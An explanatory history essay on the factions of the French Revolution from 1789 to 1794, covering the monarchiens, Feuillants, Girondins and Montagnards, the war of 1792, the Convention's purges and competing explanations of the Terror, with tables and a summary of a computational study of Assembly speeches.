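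The monarchiens wanted a constitution like Britain's, with two chambers and a king who could veto laws outright. Their leaders were Jean-Joseph Mounier, a judge from Grenoble, and Pierre-Victor Malouet, a former colonial official.

The Jacobins, to their left, were members of a Paris political club with hundreds of provincial affiliates. At first the club included nearly the whole left of the Assembly, from firm supporters of a constitutional king to Maximilien Robespierre, a lawyer from Arras who wanted votes for all men. According to the textbook *World History*, the club's moderates formed the Feuillants when they left to defend the king's position. The Feuillants' leaders, Antoine Barnave, Adrien Duport and Alexandre de Lameth, had been among the most radical deputies in 1789.

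The last group formed around Jacques-Pierre Brissot, a journalist who entered the next assembly in October 1791. Historians later called its members Girondins because several came from the Gironde, the area around Bordeaux. They still belonged to the Jacobin Club, where they and Robespierre were rivals for months.

This table shows what most deputies accepted at four moments, and what they rejected on either side.

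| Date | Accepted | Too royalist | Too radical |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1789 | One chamber, and a king who can delay laws | Two chambers, and a king who can block laws | A king with no veto |
| July 1791 | Louis keeps his throne after trying to flee | A stronger king | Removing Louis or declaring a republic |
| April 1792 | War with Austria, with Brissot's allies as ministers | Peace and a stronger king | Removing Louis |
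| September 1792 | A republic | Any king | Dividing up large estates |

Barnave helped defeat the monarchiens in 1789, but two years later he was defending the king against republicans. By July 1792 Brissot was also defending the king against them.

### The two-chamber plan

The monarchiens were influential at first. Mounier had proposed the oath of June 1789, and his allies held half the seats on the committee drafting the constitution. But on 10 September the Assembly rejected a second chamber by 849 votes to 89, and the next day it voted to let the king delay laws but not block them permanently.

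Most deputies on the left feared that an upper house would bring back the power of the nobles they had just defeated. Some provincial nobles also voted against it, expecting the great families at court to fill the seats. Monarchiens complained that other royalists had opposed the plan in the hope that a constitution with a single chamber would collapse sooner. Even if they were right, more than 380 deputies would have had to change sides to reverse the result, so such tactical voting can hardly explain the defeat.

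In October a crowd from Paris, led by women angry about the price of bread, marched to the palace at Versailles and made the royal family move to the capital. Mounier resigned and went home, hoping the provinces would rise against what had happened. They did not, and he left France the following year. Malouet stayed in the Assembly, where he sat on the right.

### The clergy's oath

The Assembly had taken the Church's property to pay the state's debts, so it had to pay the clergy. In July 1790 it passed the Civil Constitution of the Clergy, which redrew the dioceses to match the new administrative map and had voters elect priests and bishops. In November it ordered clergy in public posts to swear an oath to the constitution or lose their jobs.

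Many deputies saw this as an administrative reform and expected almost everyone to swear. About half the parish priests refused, as did all but a handful of bishops, and the Pope condemned the reform in the spring of 1791. Villagers who had no quarrel with the Revolution now had to choose between it and their priest. The later American gag rule was also an extreme demand from people in power, and it made enemies in a similar way, by turning a dispute that many people had ignored into one that affected them directly.

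Louis, a devout Catholic, approved the oath under pressure, but he had already begun to look for help abroad. *The King Seeks Foreign Assistance*, in CHNM's online archive of revolutionary documents, contains a letter dated 20 November 1790, a week before the Assembly voted for the oath. In it he authorises the Baron de Breteuil, a former minister in exile, to ask secretly whether other governments would intervene. A few historians have argued that Breteuil forged the letter, though most accept it as genuine.

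### The king's flight and the Champ de Mars

On the night of 20 June 1791 the royal family fled Paris for the eastern frontier. Local people stopped them at the town of Varennes. Louis had left behind a statement rejecting much of the constitution that the Assembly had spent two years writing.

The plan for a constitutional monarchy depended on Louis XVI's good faith. Andress (2024), in *Who to Trust?*, quotes two deputies who wrote in July 1789 that they did not doubt the king's heart, only those of his advisers. After the king's flight to Varennes, the Assembly's leaders continued to profess trust in him by announcing that he had been abducted. In Andress's view, events over the next year proved that even pretending to trust Louis's intentions had been a mistake.

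On 15 July 1791 the Assembly decided that Louis XVI would keep his throne. Barnave asked the deputies whether they were going to end the Revolution or begin it again, and warned that the next step towards equality would be an attack on property. Almost all the deputies in the Jacobin Club then left to form the Feuillants. Robespierre was one of the few who stayed.

Republicans gathered on 17 July 1791 at the Champ de Mars, a parade ground in Paris, to sign a petition against the king. That morning, members of the crowd killed two men they found hiding under a platform there. The Marquis de Lafayette, who commanded the city's National Guard, brought in his men, and they fired on the crowd. Between 12 and 50 people died. The authorities then arrested radicals and closed some of their newspapers.

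In September 1791 the republican campaign looked like a failure that had provoked a backlash. The demand for a republic may have helped the Feuillants by making the defence of Louis look like the sensible middle course, as the contrast effect would predict. France became a republic a year later, but the petitioners can't take much of the credit, because a war had started in the meantime.

The Feuillants' victory was weaker than it looked. Most provincial clubs stayed with the Jacobins or soon returned to them. The Feuillants also wanted to strengthen the king before the constitution became final, but they needed votes from the right, and much of the right had stopped taking part. *The Origins of Contemporary France*, by the nineteenth-century historian Hippolyte Taine, reports that 132 deputies were missing at a roll call on 12 July.

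Louis accepted the constitution that September. It let him delay laws. Lumen Learning's *The Constitution of 1791* explains that it also divided the population into active citizens, who had political rights, and passive citizens, who did not. Barnave and his friends thought the constitution too weak, and the king disliked it. Because of a vote in May, they also could not sit in the assembly that would have to make it work.

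### Royalists who voted with Robespierre

On 16 May 1791 Robespierre proposed that no member of the Assembly should be eligible for the next one. In the speech, printed in *Discours par Maximilien Robespierre*, he compared the deputies to victorious but tired athletes who should leave the field to fresh successors. He also attacked clever orators who dominated one assembly and might use their position to control another. He named no one, but Barnave, Duport and Lameth were the obvious targets. The motion passed easily, with many royalists in favour.

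Their vote is a standard example of the politique du pire, which means supporting the worse outcome in the hope that it will discredit one's opponents. On this reading, royalists wanted an inexperienced assembly to fail so badly that France would beg the king to take over.

The gamble can make sense to someone who dislikes the moderate outcome enough. Suppose a royalist values a full restoration of the king's power at 100, the Feuillants' constitution at 10 and radical rule at 0. Helping the radicals is worthwhile if the chance that their failure leads to a restoration is above 10%. If the royalist values the constitution at 60, the chance has to be above 60%. Both figures assume that radical rule can't be much worse than what already exists. If radical rule is worth −100, because the radicals may confiscate the royalist's land and execute the king, even a royalist who values the constitution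 at 10 needs a chance above 55%.

The motive is less well documented than the vote. Taine blames the conservatives' grudges, the deputies' weariness and help from the court. He quotes Malouet's later comment that the royalists had only "one great mistake" left to make, and made it. That comment is Malouet's judgment of the result, not evidence of what the others intended. Royalists hated Barnave and his friends for what they had done in 1789, so they had a plain reason to want them out. Some may also have made an ordinary political miscalculation, expecting voters to choose a more conservative assembly.

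The effect of the rule is also uncertain. By the usual count, 264 of the 745 new deputies joined the Feuillants, 136 were Jacobins and 345 belonged to neither group. If that count is right, the rule did not give the radicals control of the Assembly. But *World History* reports that some historians count about 165 Feuillants and 330 Jacobins, with most of the remaining 350 usually voting with the left. The clubs' own membership figures also differ from historians' name-by-name analyses.

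The Feuillants had lost their best speakers. Barnave, no longer a deputy, was reduced to advising Queen Marie Antoinette in secret letters, and she did not trust him. Robespierre had also lost his seat, but he could still speak at the Jacobin Club, where many of the new deputies came to listen.

### Pétion or Lafayette

In November 1791 Lafayette stood for mayor of Paris against Jérôme Pétion, a Jacobin with republican sympathies. The mayor could decide whether to call out the National Guard against a crowd. Taine says that the court voted for Pétion. This looks perverse, since Lafayette wanted to keep the king on his throne.

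The court's reasons seem to have been personal. Bertrand de Molleville, then the navy minister, recalled in his memoirs that the queen thought Lafayette wanted to be mayor of Paris only so that he could become mayor of the palace, the title of the officials who had ruled in place of early medieval kings. She considered Pétion a republican but too foolish to lead a party. Lafayette had also been practically the royal family's jailer after Varennes. If Bertrand's memory is reliable, the queen chose Pétion because she wrongly thought him less dangerous, rather than to pursue the politique du pire.

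The court's votes may not have mattered either. According to the biography *Jérôme Pétion de Villeneuve*, Pétion won 60% of the votes on a turnout of only 10%. Even if Lafayette received all the other votes, one in six of Pétion's voters would have had to switch for him to draw level. With so few people voting, an organised group of royalists could have made up that share, but nobody recorded how many there were.

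### Brissot and Robespierre on war

French nobles who had fled the Revolution were gathering armed men in small German states near the border. In August 1791, Marie Antoinette's brother Leopold II, the ruler of Austria and Holy Roman Emperor, had declared with the king of Prussia that they would act to help Louis if the other powers joined them. Leopold knew that Britain would not, so he probably hoped to frighten the French without fighting. Instead, his threats helped the people in Paris who wanted war.

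Brissot led them. From October 1791 he argued that France should attack the rulers who sheltered the exiles. He said the war would make the Revolution safe if the king led it honestly, and would expose him if he betrayed it. "We need great treasons," Brissot told the Jacobins in December. He also promised a crusade for universal liberty, in which foreign peoples would welcome French soldiers.

Robespierre answered Brissot at the club on 2 January 1792. He argued mainly that the court would run the war. Brissot had admitted that the exiles, the ministers and the schemers at court all liked the idea of war, and Robespierre saw this as a reason to suspect a trap. He also pointed out that the American colonists, whom Brissot cited as a model, had not fought for their freedom under British generals.

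He also doubted that foreigners would welcome an invasion. "No one loves armed missionaries," he said, adding that instinct and prudence both lead people first to drive them out as enemies. Germans knew far more about Louis XIV's army burning the Palatinate a century earlier than about the French constitution. Robespierre also argued that revolutions usually begin when nobles and the rich resist a king, but aristocrats elsewhere had seen what happened to the French nobility and would side with their rulers. He wanted France to secure its own freedom before offering it to anyone else.

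Brissot and Robespierre also disagreed about the value of distrust. By Robespierre's account, Brissot called it a dreadful state that kept the king's government and the legislature from working together. Two weeks earlier, Robespierre had called it the guardian of the people's rights and said it was to liberty what jealousy is to love. Brissot's position was awkward because he was asking the Jacobins to trust the ministers with an army while hoping that the war would expose traitors.

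Neither the radicals nor the moderates agreed among themselves about the war.

| Who | Position | What they expected from war |
|---|---|---|
| Brissot's faction | For | The king would have to choose a side, and the Revolution would spread |
| Lafayette and his allies | For a short war | A stronger army and government, under their influence |
| Louis XVI and Marie Antoinette | For, by December 1791 | Defeat, after which foreign powers or a frightened public would restore the king's authority |
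| Barnave, Duport and Lameth | Against | The end of the constitution |
| Robespierre | Against | Betrayal by the court, or rule by a victorious general |

Robespierre was extreme on most domestic questions but cautious about war, and Barnave, whom he despised, agreed with him on this. But when Louis came to the Assembly on 20 April 1792 to propose war on Austria, only about seven deputies voted against it.

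### What the court hoped for

The court's support for war is the best example of the politique du pire in these years, although Louis came to it slowly. According to CHNM's *Louis Accepts the Constitution*, he had accepted the constitution partly because he feared civil war more than becoming a constitutional monarch. He asked his exiled brothers to give up their plans for an armed coup. Bertrand recalled him saying that applying the constitution to the letter was the best way to show the nation what needed changing. Louis was already hoping that the constitution would be discredited, but by its own faults, without his making anything worse.

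The queen was less patient. On 8 September 1791 she wrote to Leopold that only armed force could repair what armed force had destroyed (translated in CHNM's *Marie Antoinette's View of the Revolution*). At that stage she mainly wanted the foreign powers to mass troops on the frontier and intimidate the Assembly. In December, when French politicians began to call for an attack, she wrote to her confidant Axel von Fersen that they were imbeciles who could not see that they were serving the royal family's interests. That month Louis told Breteuil that a war between states would be much better than a civil war, and that France was in no condition to fight even half a campaign. In March 1792 the queen passed what she knew of the French war plans to the Austrians.

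These letters show a king publicly backing a war that he expected his own country to lose. Historians disagree about how far his hopes explain the declaration of war. C. A. Fyffe's older history, sold as *Europe in the 19th Century*, describes him giving way to his ministers and to a national demand for war. World History Encyclopedia's *Louis XVI, the Girondins, & the Road to Revolutionary War (1791-92)* notes that some historians have seen the war as little more than a Girondin grab for power and a secret royal ploy. But many people in France sincerely thought war was necessary to expose traitors and free other nations. Louis could have wanted the war in December and felt trapped by it in April. The majority for war was so large that he could not have stopped it for long, but by encouraging it he made its opponents' task harder.

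### How the war brought down the monarchy

The war began badly, as the king had expected. In late April French troops fled from the Austrians, and some of them murdered their own general. The defeats made people rightly suspect Louis of treason, as Brissot had predicted, rather than turn to him for protection.

Brissot's allies, who had become ministers in March, used the crisis to pressure the king. The Assembly voted to deport priests who had refused the oath and to bring 20,000 provincial guardsmen to a camp near Paris. Louis vetoed both measures and dismissed the ministers. On 20 June a crowd forced its way into the Tuileries, the royal palace in Paris, and made Louis put on a red cap of liberty. According to Archontology, a reference site on officeholders, Pétion, the mayor, allowed the crowd to overrun the palace. Local officials suspended him, and a week later the Assembly reinstated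 him.

Lafayette then left his army and came to Paris to demand action against the Jacobins. The court gave him no support, and he later claimed that the queen had warned Pétion of his plan to rally the National Guard. She reportedly said it would be better to die than to owe their rescue to him.

The court's remaining hope was the Prussian and Austrian army under the Duke of Brunswick. On 25 July he issued a manifesto threatening to destroy Paris if anyone harmed the royal family. The queen had asked for such a threat, expecting it to protect them. Instead, it enraged Parisians and seemed to confirm that Louis was on the enemy's side. On 3 August Pétion, whom the queen had thought too foolish to be dangerous, asked the Assembly on behalf of the districts of Paris to depose the king.

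By then Brissot was trying to stop the unrest he had helped to start. He wanted his friends back in the ministry, and the threat of an uprising was useful to him only as long as no uprising happened. On 25 July he told the Assembly that the law should punish anyone who tried to set up a republic at that moment. Three of his allies wrote privately to the court to suggest terms. But Brissot could not have called off the unrest in return, because he did not control the Paris districts or the guardsmen arriving from the provinces. Louis was waiting for Brunswick's army and did not want Brissot's help anyway.

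On 10 August armed Parisians and provincial guardsmen stormed the Tuileries, and hundreds died on each side. The Assembly suspended the king and called elections for a National Convention, which abolished the monarchy on 21 September.

Brissot had been right that war would expose Louis, but he had assumed his own faction would benefit. People who now believed the king had been a traitor all along had more reason to admire those who had never trusted him. Robespierre had opposed the war because he distrusted the king, while Brissot had offered to work with the king's ministers and had defended the throne two weeks before it fell. In early September, while crowds were killing more than a thousand prisoners in the jails of Paris, officials from the new city government searched Brissot's home for evidence of treason.

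Brissot's faction, the Girondins, took an early lead in the Convention. *January 20, 1792*, an introduction to his last big speech for war, says that wartime conditions led to the faction's overthrow in the crisis of 31 May to 2 June 1793. Brissot was guillotined that October. By the end of the year, dozens of Girondins had died by execution or suicide, according to Reason's *What Republicans and Democrats Can Learn From the Jacobins' Spiraling Crisis*.

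## The French Revolution, 1792 to 1794: the Terror and its causes

The National Convention, which had 749 deputies, first met in September 1792, when the deposed king was already in prison. Brissot's Girondins now sat on the right. The Montagnards ("the Mountain"), named after the high benches they occupied, sat opposite them, and their leaders included Robespierre, Georges Danton and the journalist Jean-Paul Marat. Most deputies belonged to neither group. Almost no deputies still defended monarchy, so the Girondins, who had been the radicals of the previous assembly, were now moderates even though their views had changed little.

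### The king's trial

Most Montagnards wanted to execute Louis XVI, while the Girondins were divided, according to Lumen Learning's *The First French Republic and Regicide*. *Trial and Execution of Louis XVI* (Mark, 2022) describes an early Girondin proposal to do nothing and keep the king as a hostage.

Some deputies objected to a trial, for opposite reasons. Charles Morisson argued that the constitution of 1791 had made the king's person inviolable, so the law allowed no punishment beyond losing the throne. Louis-Antoine de Saint-Just, a 25-year-old Montagnard, wanted Louis punished as an enemy without a trial, since "no one can reign innocently". Robespierre agreed, arguing that a trial would mean that Louis might be innocent and the Republic illegitimate. The Convention chose a trial, which lay between the two positions. The contrast effect would predict this, but most deputies were lawyers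 and would probably have wanted a trial anyway.

On 15 January 1793, 693 deputies found Louis guilty and nobody voted to acquit him. The official record, the Convention nationale's *Appels nominaux*, prints the reasons 37 deputies gave for their answers. Several said they were legislators and had no right to act as judges. One deputy, Noël, declined to judge Louis because his own son had died fighting on the frontier.

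The Girondins wanted to submit the judgment to the voters, but this "appeal to the people" lost by 424 votes to 283. On the sentence, 361 of the 721 deputies present voted for death without conditions, the smallest possible majority. Another 26 voted for death but asked the Convention to consider a delay, which is why Nathan, a French textbook publisher, gives the total for death as 387. A final motion for a reprieve failed by 380 to 310, and Louis was guillotined on 21 January.

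In January 1793, 334 deputies refused to vote for Louis XVI's immediate death, even though they had to announce their votes aloud in front of packed galleries. Fourteen months later, no deputy voted against prosecuting Danton.

### Marat's trial and the purge of 2 June

By March 1793 France was at war with Britain and Spain as well as Austria and Prussia, and peasants in the Vendée, in the west, had risen against conscription. On 10 March the Convention set up a Revolutionary Tribunal to try political crimes (Scurr, 2015, *When the money ran out, so did the idealism in post-Revolutionary France*). Danton had urged the Convention to "be terrible" so that the people would not have to be. He meant that official justice might prevent another massacre in the prisons. In early April Charles-François Dumouriez, a leading general with Girondin friends, defected to the Austrians.

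The Jacobin Club then sent out an address, which Marat signed as the club's president, urging the provinces to demand the recall of deputies who had tried to save the king. In January, 283 deputies had voted for the appeal to the people, and by April they could lose their seats for that vote.

The Girondins decided to prosecute Marat. On 1 April the Convention had partly lifted its members' immunity from arrest, and about two weeks later it sent him to the Revolutionary Tribunal. In *Elle n'a pas même épargné ses membres !*, a study of how the Convention purged itself, Harder (2015) calls this the first trial of an elected representative. Even some of Marat's enemies were uneasy about the prosecution, and 48 deputies declined to vote because he had so often attacked them in print. The tribunal acquitted him, and his supporters carried him back to the Convention in triumph.

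Reason quotes the historian Jeremy Popkin, who judges that the Girondins set a precedent that others later used against them. Their move against Marat did make it easier to arrest a deputy, because it strengthened the Montagnards' legal argument, but the Montagnards already wanted to arrest Girondins. Harder reports that a Paris neighbourhood assembly attacked deputies' immunity on 8 April and that Robespierre demanded the trial of three leading Girondins on 10 April, both before the vote on Marat.

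The Girondins also used extreme language. In late May Maximin Isnard, then president of the Convention, warned that if Parisians attacked the deputies, people would soon search the banks of the Seine for signs that the city had existed. Like the Duke of Brunswick's similar threat the previous summer, the warning did not help the side that made it.

On 2 June the Paris National Guard surrounded the Convention with cannon and refused to let the deputies leave. The deputies voted to suspend 29 Girondins and put them under house arrest. Isnard offered to give up his seat, but Jean-Denis Lanjuinais replied that nobody could make a sacrifice under constraint. Revolutionary Duchess' *Purge of the Girondins. Part 2* explains that the purge provoked several departments into trying to organise a military campaign against Paris, which became known as the Federalist Revolt. In July a Girondin sympathiser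 stabbed Marat to death.

### Taking the radicals' programme and arresting the radicals

The Montagnards had rivals on their left too. The Enragés ("madmen"), a loose group around the former priest Jacques Roux, wanted price controls on food and the death penalty for hoarders. Robespierre had little sympathy for them at first. When Parisians raided grocers' shops in February 1793, he complained that the people should rise for something better than "paltry merchandise".

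But the Montagnards needed the crowds Roux was addressing. In May they supported a maximum price for grain. On 5 September demonstrators filled the Convention and demanded bread and harsher measures against the Revolution's enemies. By the end of the month the Convention had capped wages and the prices of most necessities. The Law of Suspects of 17 September ordered the arrest of anyone whose conduct, connections or words seemed to favour tyranny. That month the authorities jailed Roux, who later killed himself in prison.

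This was accommodation of the kind European mainstream parties have practised with the radical right, except that the accommodating party also jailed its rival. Roux's demands had moved policy a long way, but he gained nothing from it, and the same emergency laws soon threatened other radicals.

In October the Convention sent the Girondin leaders to the Revolutionary Tribunal, which condemned them to death. Until then, according to La Vie des idées (2014), the Jacobins' opponents had lost their seats, resigned or gone into exile, but no deputy had died on the scaffold. Robespierre presented the decision as a sacrifice, asking who could doubt the Convention's devotion when it "had not even spared its own members". More than seventy other deputies had protested against the June purge, and he protected them by keeping them in prison and away from the tribunal.

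### Robespierre against both sides

By early 1794 Robespierre's group had critics both more and less radical than itself. Jacques Hébert, whose newspaper was popular with Parisian artisans, wanted more executions and an assault on Christianity. Robespierre thought the attack on religion would make needless enemies. In March some of Hébert's allies called for an insurrection, and the government had Hébert and his associates executed on 24 March.

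By then Danton and the journalist Camille Desmoulins were asking for clemency. In the spring of 1793 Desmoulins had said that the Paris neighbourhoods should demand that 22 deputies be expelled. That winter he proposed releasing many of the suspects in prison. His views on mercy had changed, but a year earlier a wish to limit the killing would hardly have counted as treason. He and Danton were guillotined on 5 April 1794, less than two weeks after Hébert.

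Harder suggests that the purges of Hébert and Danton were connected. Hébert's allies had accused the deputies of thinking themselves above the people, and arresting someone as famous as Danton showed that the Convention gave its own members no privileges. When the deputy Louis Legendre asked his colleagues to let Danton speak in his own defence, Robespierre answered that whoever trembled at that moment was guilty, and Legendre backed down.

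A book review published by the British Association for Romantic Studies lists Brissot, Pétion, Robespierre and the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier among the guests at Desmoulins's wedding. Of these four, only Mercier was still alive by August 1794.

### The law of 22 Prairial and the fall of Robespierre

In 1791 Robespierre tried to abolish the death penalty. On 10 June 1794, or 22 Prairial in the revolutionary calendar, he helped pass a law that denied defence lawyers to people tried by the Revolutionary Tribunal and limited its verdicts to acquittal or death. By the usual count, the tribunal sent about 1,250 people to the guillotine in the fourteen months before the law and about 1,370 in the seven weeks after it, an increase from roughly 20 a week to 200. Part of the increase came from an earlier decision to move political trials from the provinces to Paris.

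One clause also seemed to let the tribunal try deputies without the Convention's consent. On 26 July Robespierre told the Convention that it contained conspirators but refused to name them, so those who had quarrelled with him could assume he meant them. The next day, 9 Thermidor, the deputies shouted him down and ordered his arrest. Some of the plotters, such as Joseph Fouché, were not moderates and had carried out mass executions in the provinces.

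The city government tried to rally Paris to defend Robespierre, but only a minority of neighbourhoods sent men, and many of those men went home during the night. Robespierre's government had executed Hébert and weakened the local assemblies that might have organised a rescue. Robespierre was guillotined on 28 July with 21 others.

The Convention continued to purge its own members. Harder finds that at least 232 deputies, almost a third, lost their seats or their freedom in these purges between 1793 and 1795. The largest purges came before and after the months when the tribunal was busiest.

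| When | Deputies purged | Mainly |
|---|---|---|
| June 1793 | 33 | Girondins |
| October 1793 | 85 | Girondins and their sympathisers |
| March and April 1794 | 4 | Danton and his allies |
| 27 July 1794 | 5 | Robespierre and his allies |
| After Robespierre's fall | 81 | Montagnards |

The habit of purging colleagues spread even to Henri Larivière. At the king's trial he refused to vote on Louis's guilt because his conscience would not let him be both a legislator and a juror. Montagnard purges later drove him out of the Convention, and he returned after Robespierre's fall. In 1795 he said that purging his colleagues would give the Convention "a new life".

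### How many people died

According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the Revolutionary Tribunal in Paris was responsible for no more than 2,700 deaths. Across France, the government was responsible for 30,000 to 40,000, including executions without trial, lynchings and deaths in prison. These figures are based on Donald Greer's 1935 count, with Jean-Clément Martin's later corrections for the Vendée.

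The civil war in and around the Vendée killed more than 250,000 people on both sides. The essay cites Timothy Tackett's *The coming of the terror in the French Revolution*, which puts the figure at 250,000 to 300,000, including over 100,000 republicans. Some of the dead were massacred. At Nantes a representative of the Convention had as many as 4,000 prisoners drowned in the Loire, and in early 1794 army columns killed an estimated 16,000 to 40,000 inhabitants of the rebel area.

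### How moderation became dangerous

The process had four steps.

1. A minority in the legislature could overrule the majority by calling on armed Parisians. In August 1792 the previous assembly refused, by about two to one, to prosecute the Marquis de Lafayette. Two days later the crowd overthrew the king whom Lafayette had been trying to save. On 2 June 1793 the guardsmen did not even have to fire.

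2. The winners described the losers as traitors. French politicians had no accepted idea of a loyal opposition. Linton (2015), in *The Choices of Maximilien Robespierre*, explains that people expected a revolutionary leader to put the public good above his friends, his interests and his ambition. A deputy who proposed a compromise could therefore seem to have sold himself. Louis XVI, Lafayette and Dumouriez really had turned against the Revolution's governments, which made the next accusation easier to believe.

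3. Defending the accused became dangerous. The deputies who protested about the Girondins went to prison, and Legendre learned the same lesson over Danton. Staying away was no protection either, since Harder notes that Danton had been in the countryside before his arrest and Robespierre had been absent for weeks before his.

4. Once the most moderate group had gone, somebody else was the most moderate. The Feuillants had occupied that position in early 1792, the Girondins in early 1793 and Danton's friends in early 1794.

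Fear among the remaining deputies probably changed the Convention's votes more than the purges themselves did. Suppose all 749 deputies are ranked from most moderate to most radical, so that the median is number 375. If the 118 deputies purged in June and October 1793 were the most moderate, the new median is the deputy originally ranked 434, a shift of 59 places, or about 8% of the assembly. That could reverse a close vote like the one on the king's sentence, but it can't explain a unanimous vote against Danton. Many deputies must have stopped objecting, whether they kept attending or stayed at home.

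The fourth step is also too simple for 1794. Robespierre attacked Roux and Hébert, who were more radical than he was, and after Thermidor the purges moved the Convention to the right. In May 1795 Parisians invaded the hall again and killed a deputy, but this time the government defeated them with troops. Whoever controlled the armed men set the limits of acceptable opinion, which usually moved left until late 1793.

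### Three explanations

The older left-wing explanation is that circumstances forced the Terror on the government. In the summer of 1793 foreign armies were advancing from several directions, the British navy was blockading the ports, and large parts of the country were in revolt. The geography of the death sentences supports this explanation. By Greer's count, just over half came from the rebellious west and about a fifth from the south-east, where Lyon and other cities had revolted.

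War and revolt explain the timing of the Terror less well. By the end of 1793 the government had retaken Lyon and the port of Toulon and broken the main Vendée army. It still executed Hébert and Danton the following spring, and the tribunal in Paris was at its deadliest after a French victory at Fleurus, in present-day Belgium, on 26 June 1794. The revolutionaries had also created some of these threats. They had declared war on Austria, and their purge of the Girondins set off the Federalist Revolt, which they then used to justify more repression.

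François Furet, the best-known critic of this view, pointed out that France has had many national emergencies but only one Terror. He argued that once the king's authority collapsed, power belonged to whoever could most convincingly speak for the people. No election could settle who that was, so politicians competed to use the purest language and to find plots against the people. Political scientists call this outbidding, where rivals for the same supporters each take a more extreme position than the last.

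Furet's explanation works well for the Girondins. They had outbid the Feuillants over the war, and the Montagnards then outbid them over the king. But it explains the spring of 1794 badly, because Hébert was making the most radical demands when the government executed him. By then Robespierre and his colleagues on the Committee of Public Safety, the Convention's war cabinet, had police and courts and no longer depended on sounding the most radical.

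Some writers have taken Furet's argument further and treated the Terror as the origin of modern totalitarianism. Recent historians mostly reject this view. *Actualité de la Terreur* (2023) quotes Michel Biard and Marisa Linton's reminder that the Jacobins were not Bolsheviks and Robespierre was not Stalin.

Tackett explains the Terror mainly by fear. He read letters and diaries written during the Revolution, in which educated, previously peaceable people moved from hope to suspicion. Authority had broken down, rumours spread quickly, and by 1793 many politicians believed in a single grand conspiracy. That belief was false, although many smaller plots were real. Frightened people came to see violence as self-defence.

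The New York Review of Books essay objects that fear does not explain why Robespierre saved some of his opponents and condemned others, or why supposedly terrified men found time to make plans for schools and welfare. It adds that people in the 1790s wrote letters in the emotional style of popular novels, so a tearful letter is uncertain evidence of what its writer felt. It also argues that politicians could use talk of conspiracy deliberately. Brissot, for example, denounced a plot in May 1792 partly to distract attention from the failures of the war he had promoted.

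Fear best explains what Linton calls the "politicians' terror", in which a small group of leaders killed one another. These men knew their accusers personally and had seen what happened to their predecessors. War and civil war explain most of the other deaths, the great majority of which took place far from the Convention.

### What the speeches of the first assembly show

Furet's theory implies that radical speakers led the debate. Barron, Huang and colleagues (2017) tested something close to this in *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution*, a computational analysis of 44,913 speeches from the National Assembly. The speeches date from July 1789 to September 1791, ending a year before the Convention met.

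A program sorted the vocabulary into 100 topics and described each speech as a mixture of them. The researchers then measured how surprising each mixture was, given another speech:

surprise = sum over topics of s × log₂(s / p)

Here s is a topic's share of the speech and p is its share of the comparison speech. Novelty is a speech's average surprise compared with the speeches before it. Transience is the same measure compared with the speeches after it. Resonance is novelty minus transience, so it is high when a speaker introduces something new and others take it up.

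For example, suppose a debate is 90% about taxes and 10% about the Church, and a deputy gives a speech that is 20% about taxes and 80% about the Church. The speech's novelty is about 1.97. If the next speech returns to the original proportions, transience is also 1.97 and resonance is zero. If the next speech is instead 30% about taxes and 70% about the Church, transience is 0.04 and resonance is 1.93.

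New patterns of language lasted longer than they would have if the assembly had treated new and old patterns alike. Robespierre and Pétion combined above-average novelty with the highest resonance of the forty most frequent speakers. Barnave, who led the left in 1789, had below-average resonance. But the differences are modest. Pétion's average speech was 0.28 standard deviations above the mean, ahead of about 61% of speeches if the scores follow a bell curve.

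Speakers on the right introduced much less that was new than those on the left, but their resonance was about the same. Conservatives such as the Abbé Maury were good at keeping a debate on its existing subject. Radicals therefore had an advantage in changing the subject, but not necessarily in winning the argument, because the measure counts a speech as resonant even if everybody who takes up its subject disagrees with it. Robespierre's speeches were resonant, for example, but he lost on the death penalty in this assembly.

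The bias towards novelty also lasted only about a day of debate, so the study does not show the assembly's opinions moving steadily left. Another of its findings fits Furet's theory badly. From about the end of October 1790, committees that met in private increasingly brought in proposals that the assembly passed with little discussion. Barron and colleagues find that the left made better use of these committees. Some of the left's power therefore came from work that nobody in the galleries could hear, three years before the Committee of Public Safety governed France.

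### What extreme demands achieved

Several ideas that were extreme in 1789 became law within five years, and some of them lasted.

| Change | Date | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for nearly all men | August 1792 | Property rules returned in 1795; all men could vote from 1848 |
| Republic | September 1792 | Napoleon became emperor in 1804; permanent only from 1870 |
| End of seigneurial dues without compensation | July 1793 | Permanent |
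| General price controls | September 1793 | Repealed in December 1794 |
| Abolition of slavery in the colonies | February 1794 | Napoleon restored slavery in 1802; final abolition in 1848 |

Seigneurial dues were payments that peasants owed to their local lord. In August 1789, after peasants had attacked manor houses across the country, the National Assembly announced the end of feudalism but expected peasants to buy their way out of most dues. Many simply stopped paying. The legislature cancelled most of the dues in August 1792, and the Convention cancelled the rest in July 1793. The largest concessions came before the Terror, so it was not necessary for these gains. They survived because millions of peasants would have fought any attempt to bring the dues back.

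Robespierre had spoken against colonial slavery in 1791, when the Assembly was not prepared to end it. That August, enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began an uprising. Two years later, with Spain and Britain trying to seize the colony, French officials there offered freedom to win the rebels' support. The Convention extended emancipation to all the colonies in February 1794. As in the United States seventy years later, radicals had kept abolition under discussion, while war and enslaved people's resistance made it policy. When Napoleon tried to reverse emancipation in Saint-Domingue, the former slaves defeated his army and declared independence.

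So extreme advocacy deserves some credit for these reforms, since legislators in a crisis choose from ideas that somebody has already worked out. Few moderates seem to have benefited from the extremists for long. The Feuillants looked sensible beside the republicans in 1791, but Barnave, one of their leaders, went to the guillotine in November 1793. The Girondins gained nothing in January 1793 from standing between the Montagnards and the king's defenders.

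Advocates also could not choose which of their ideas would outlive them. *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the Revolution as an example of leaders killed by a political system they had built. In the essay's fictional example, the founder of a movement publicly endorses its more unyielding new leaders because she can't risk making enemies of them. Many deputies did the same under threat of death, so anyone listening to them would have overestimated support for the Terror.

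The Terror ended in 1794, but France did not return to free politics. The governments that followed relied increasingly on the army to cancel elections and suppress revolts. In 1799 Napoleon, one of the army's generals, seized power. The wars that began in 1792 had killed nearly 1.5 million French people by 1815, far more than the Terror. Advocates of extreme demands share the blame for these wars with the king, who had also wanted war.

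### What a stable democracy does not have

France in 1793 had no working constitution. The one from 1791 had fallen with the king, and the Convention suspended its replacement until the war was over. No election was scheduled at which voters could remove the deputies, and armed citizens could surround the legislature whenever it displeased them. Invasion and civil war made it reasonable to fear treason. Above all, politicians who lost a dispute could be killed, which gave them a strong reason to act against their rivals first.

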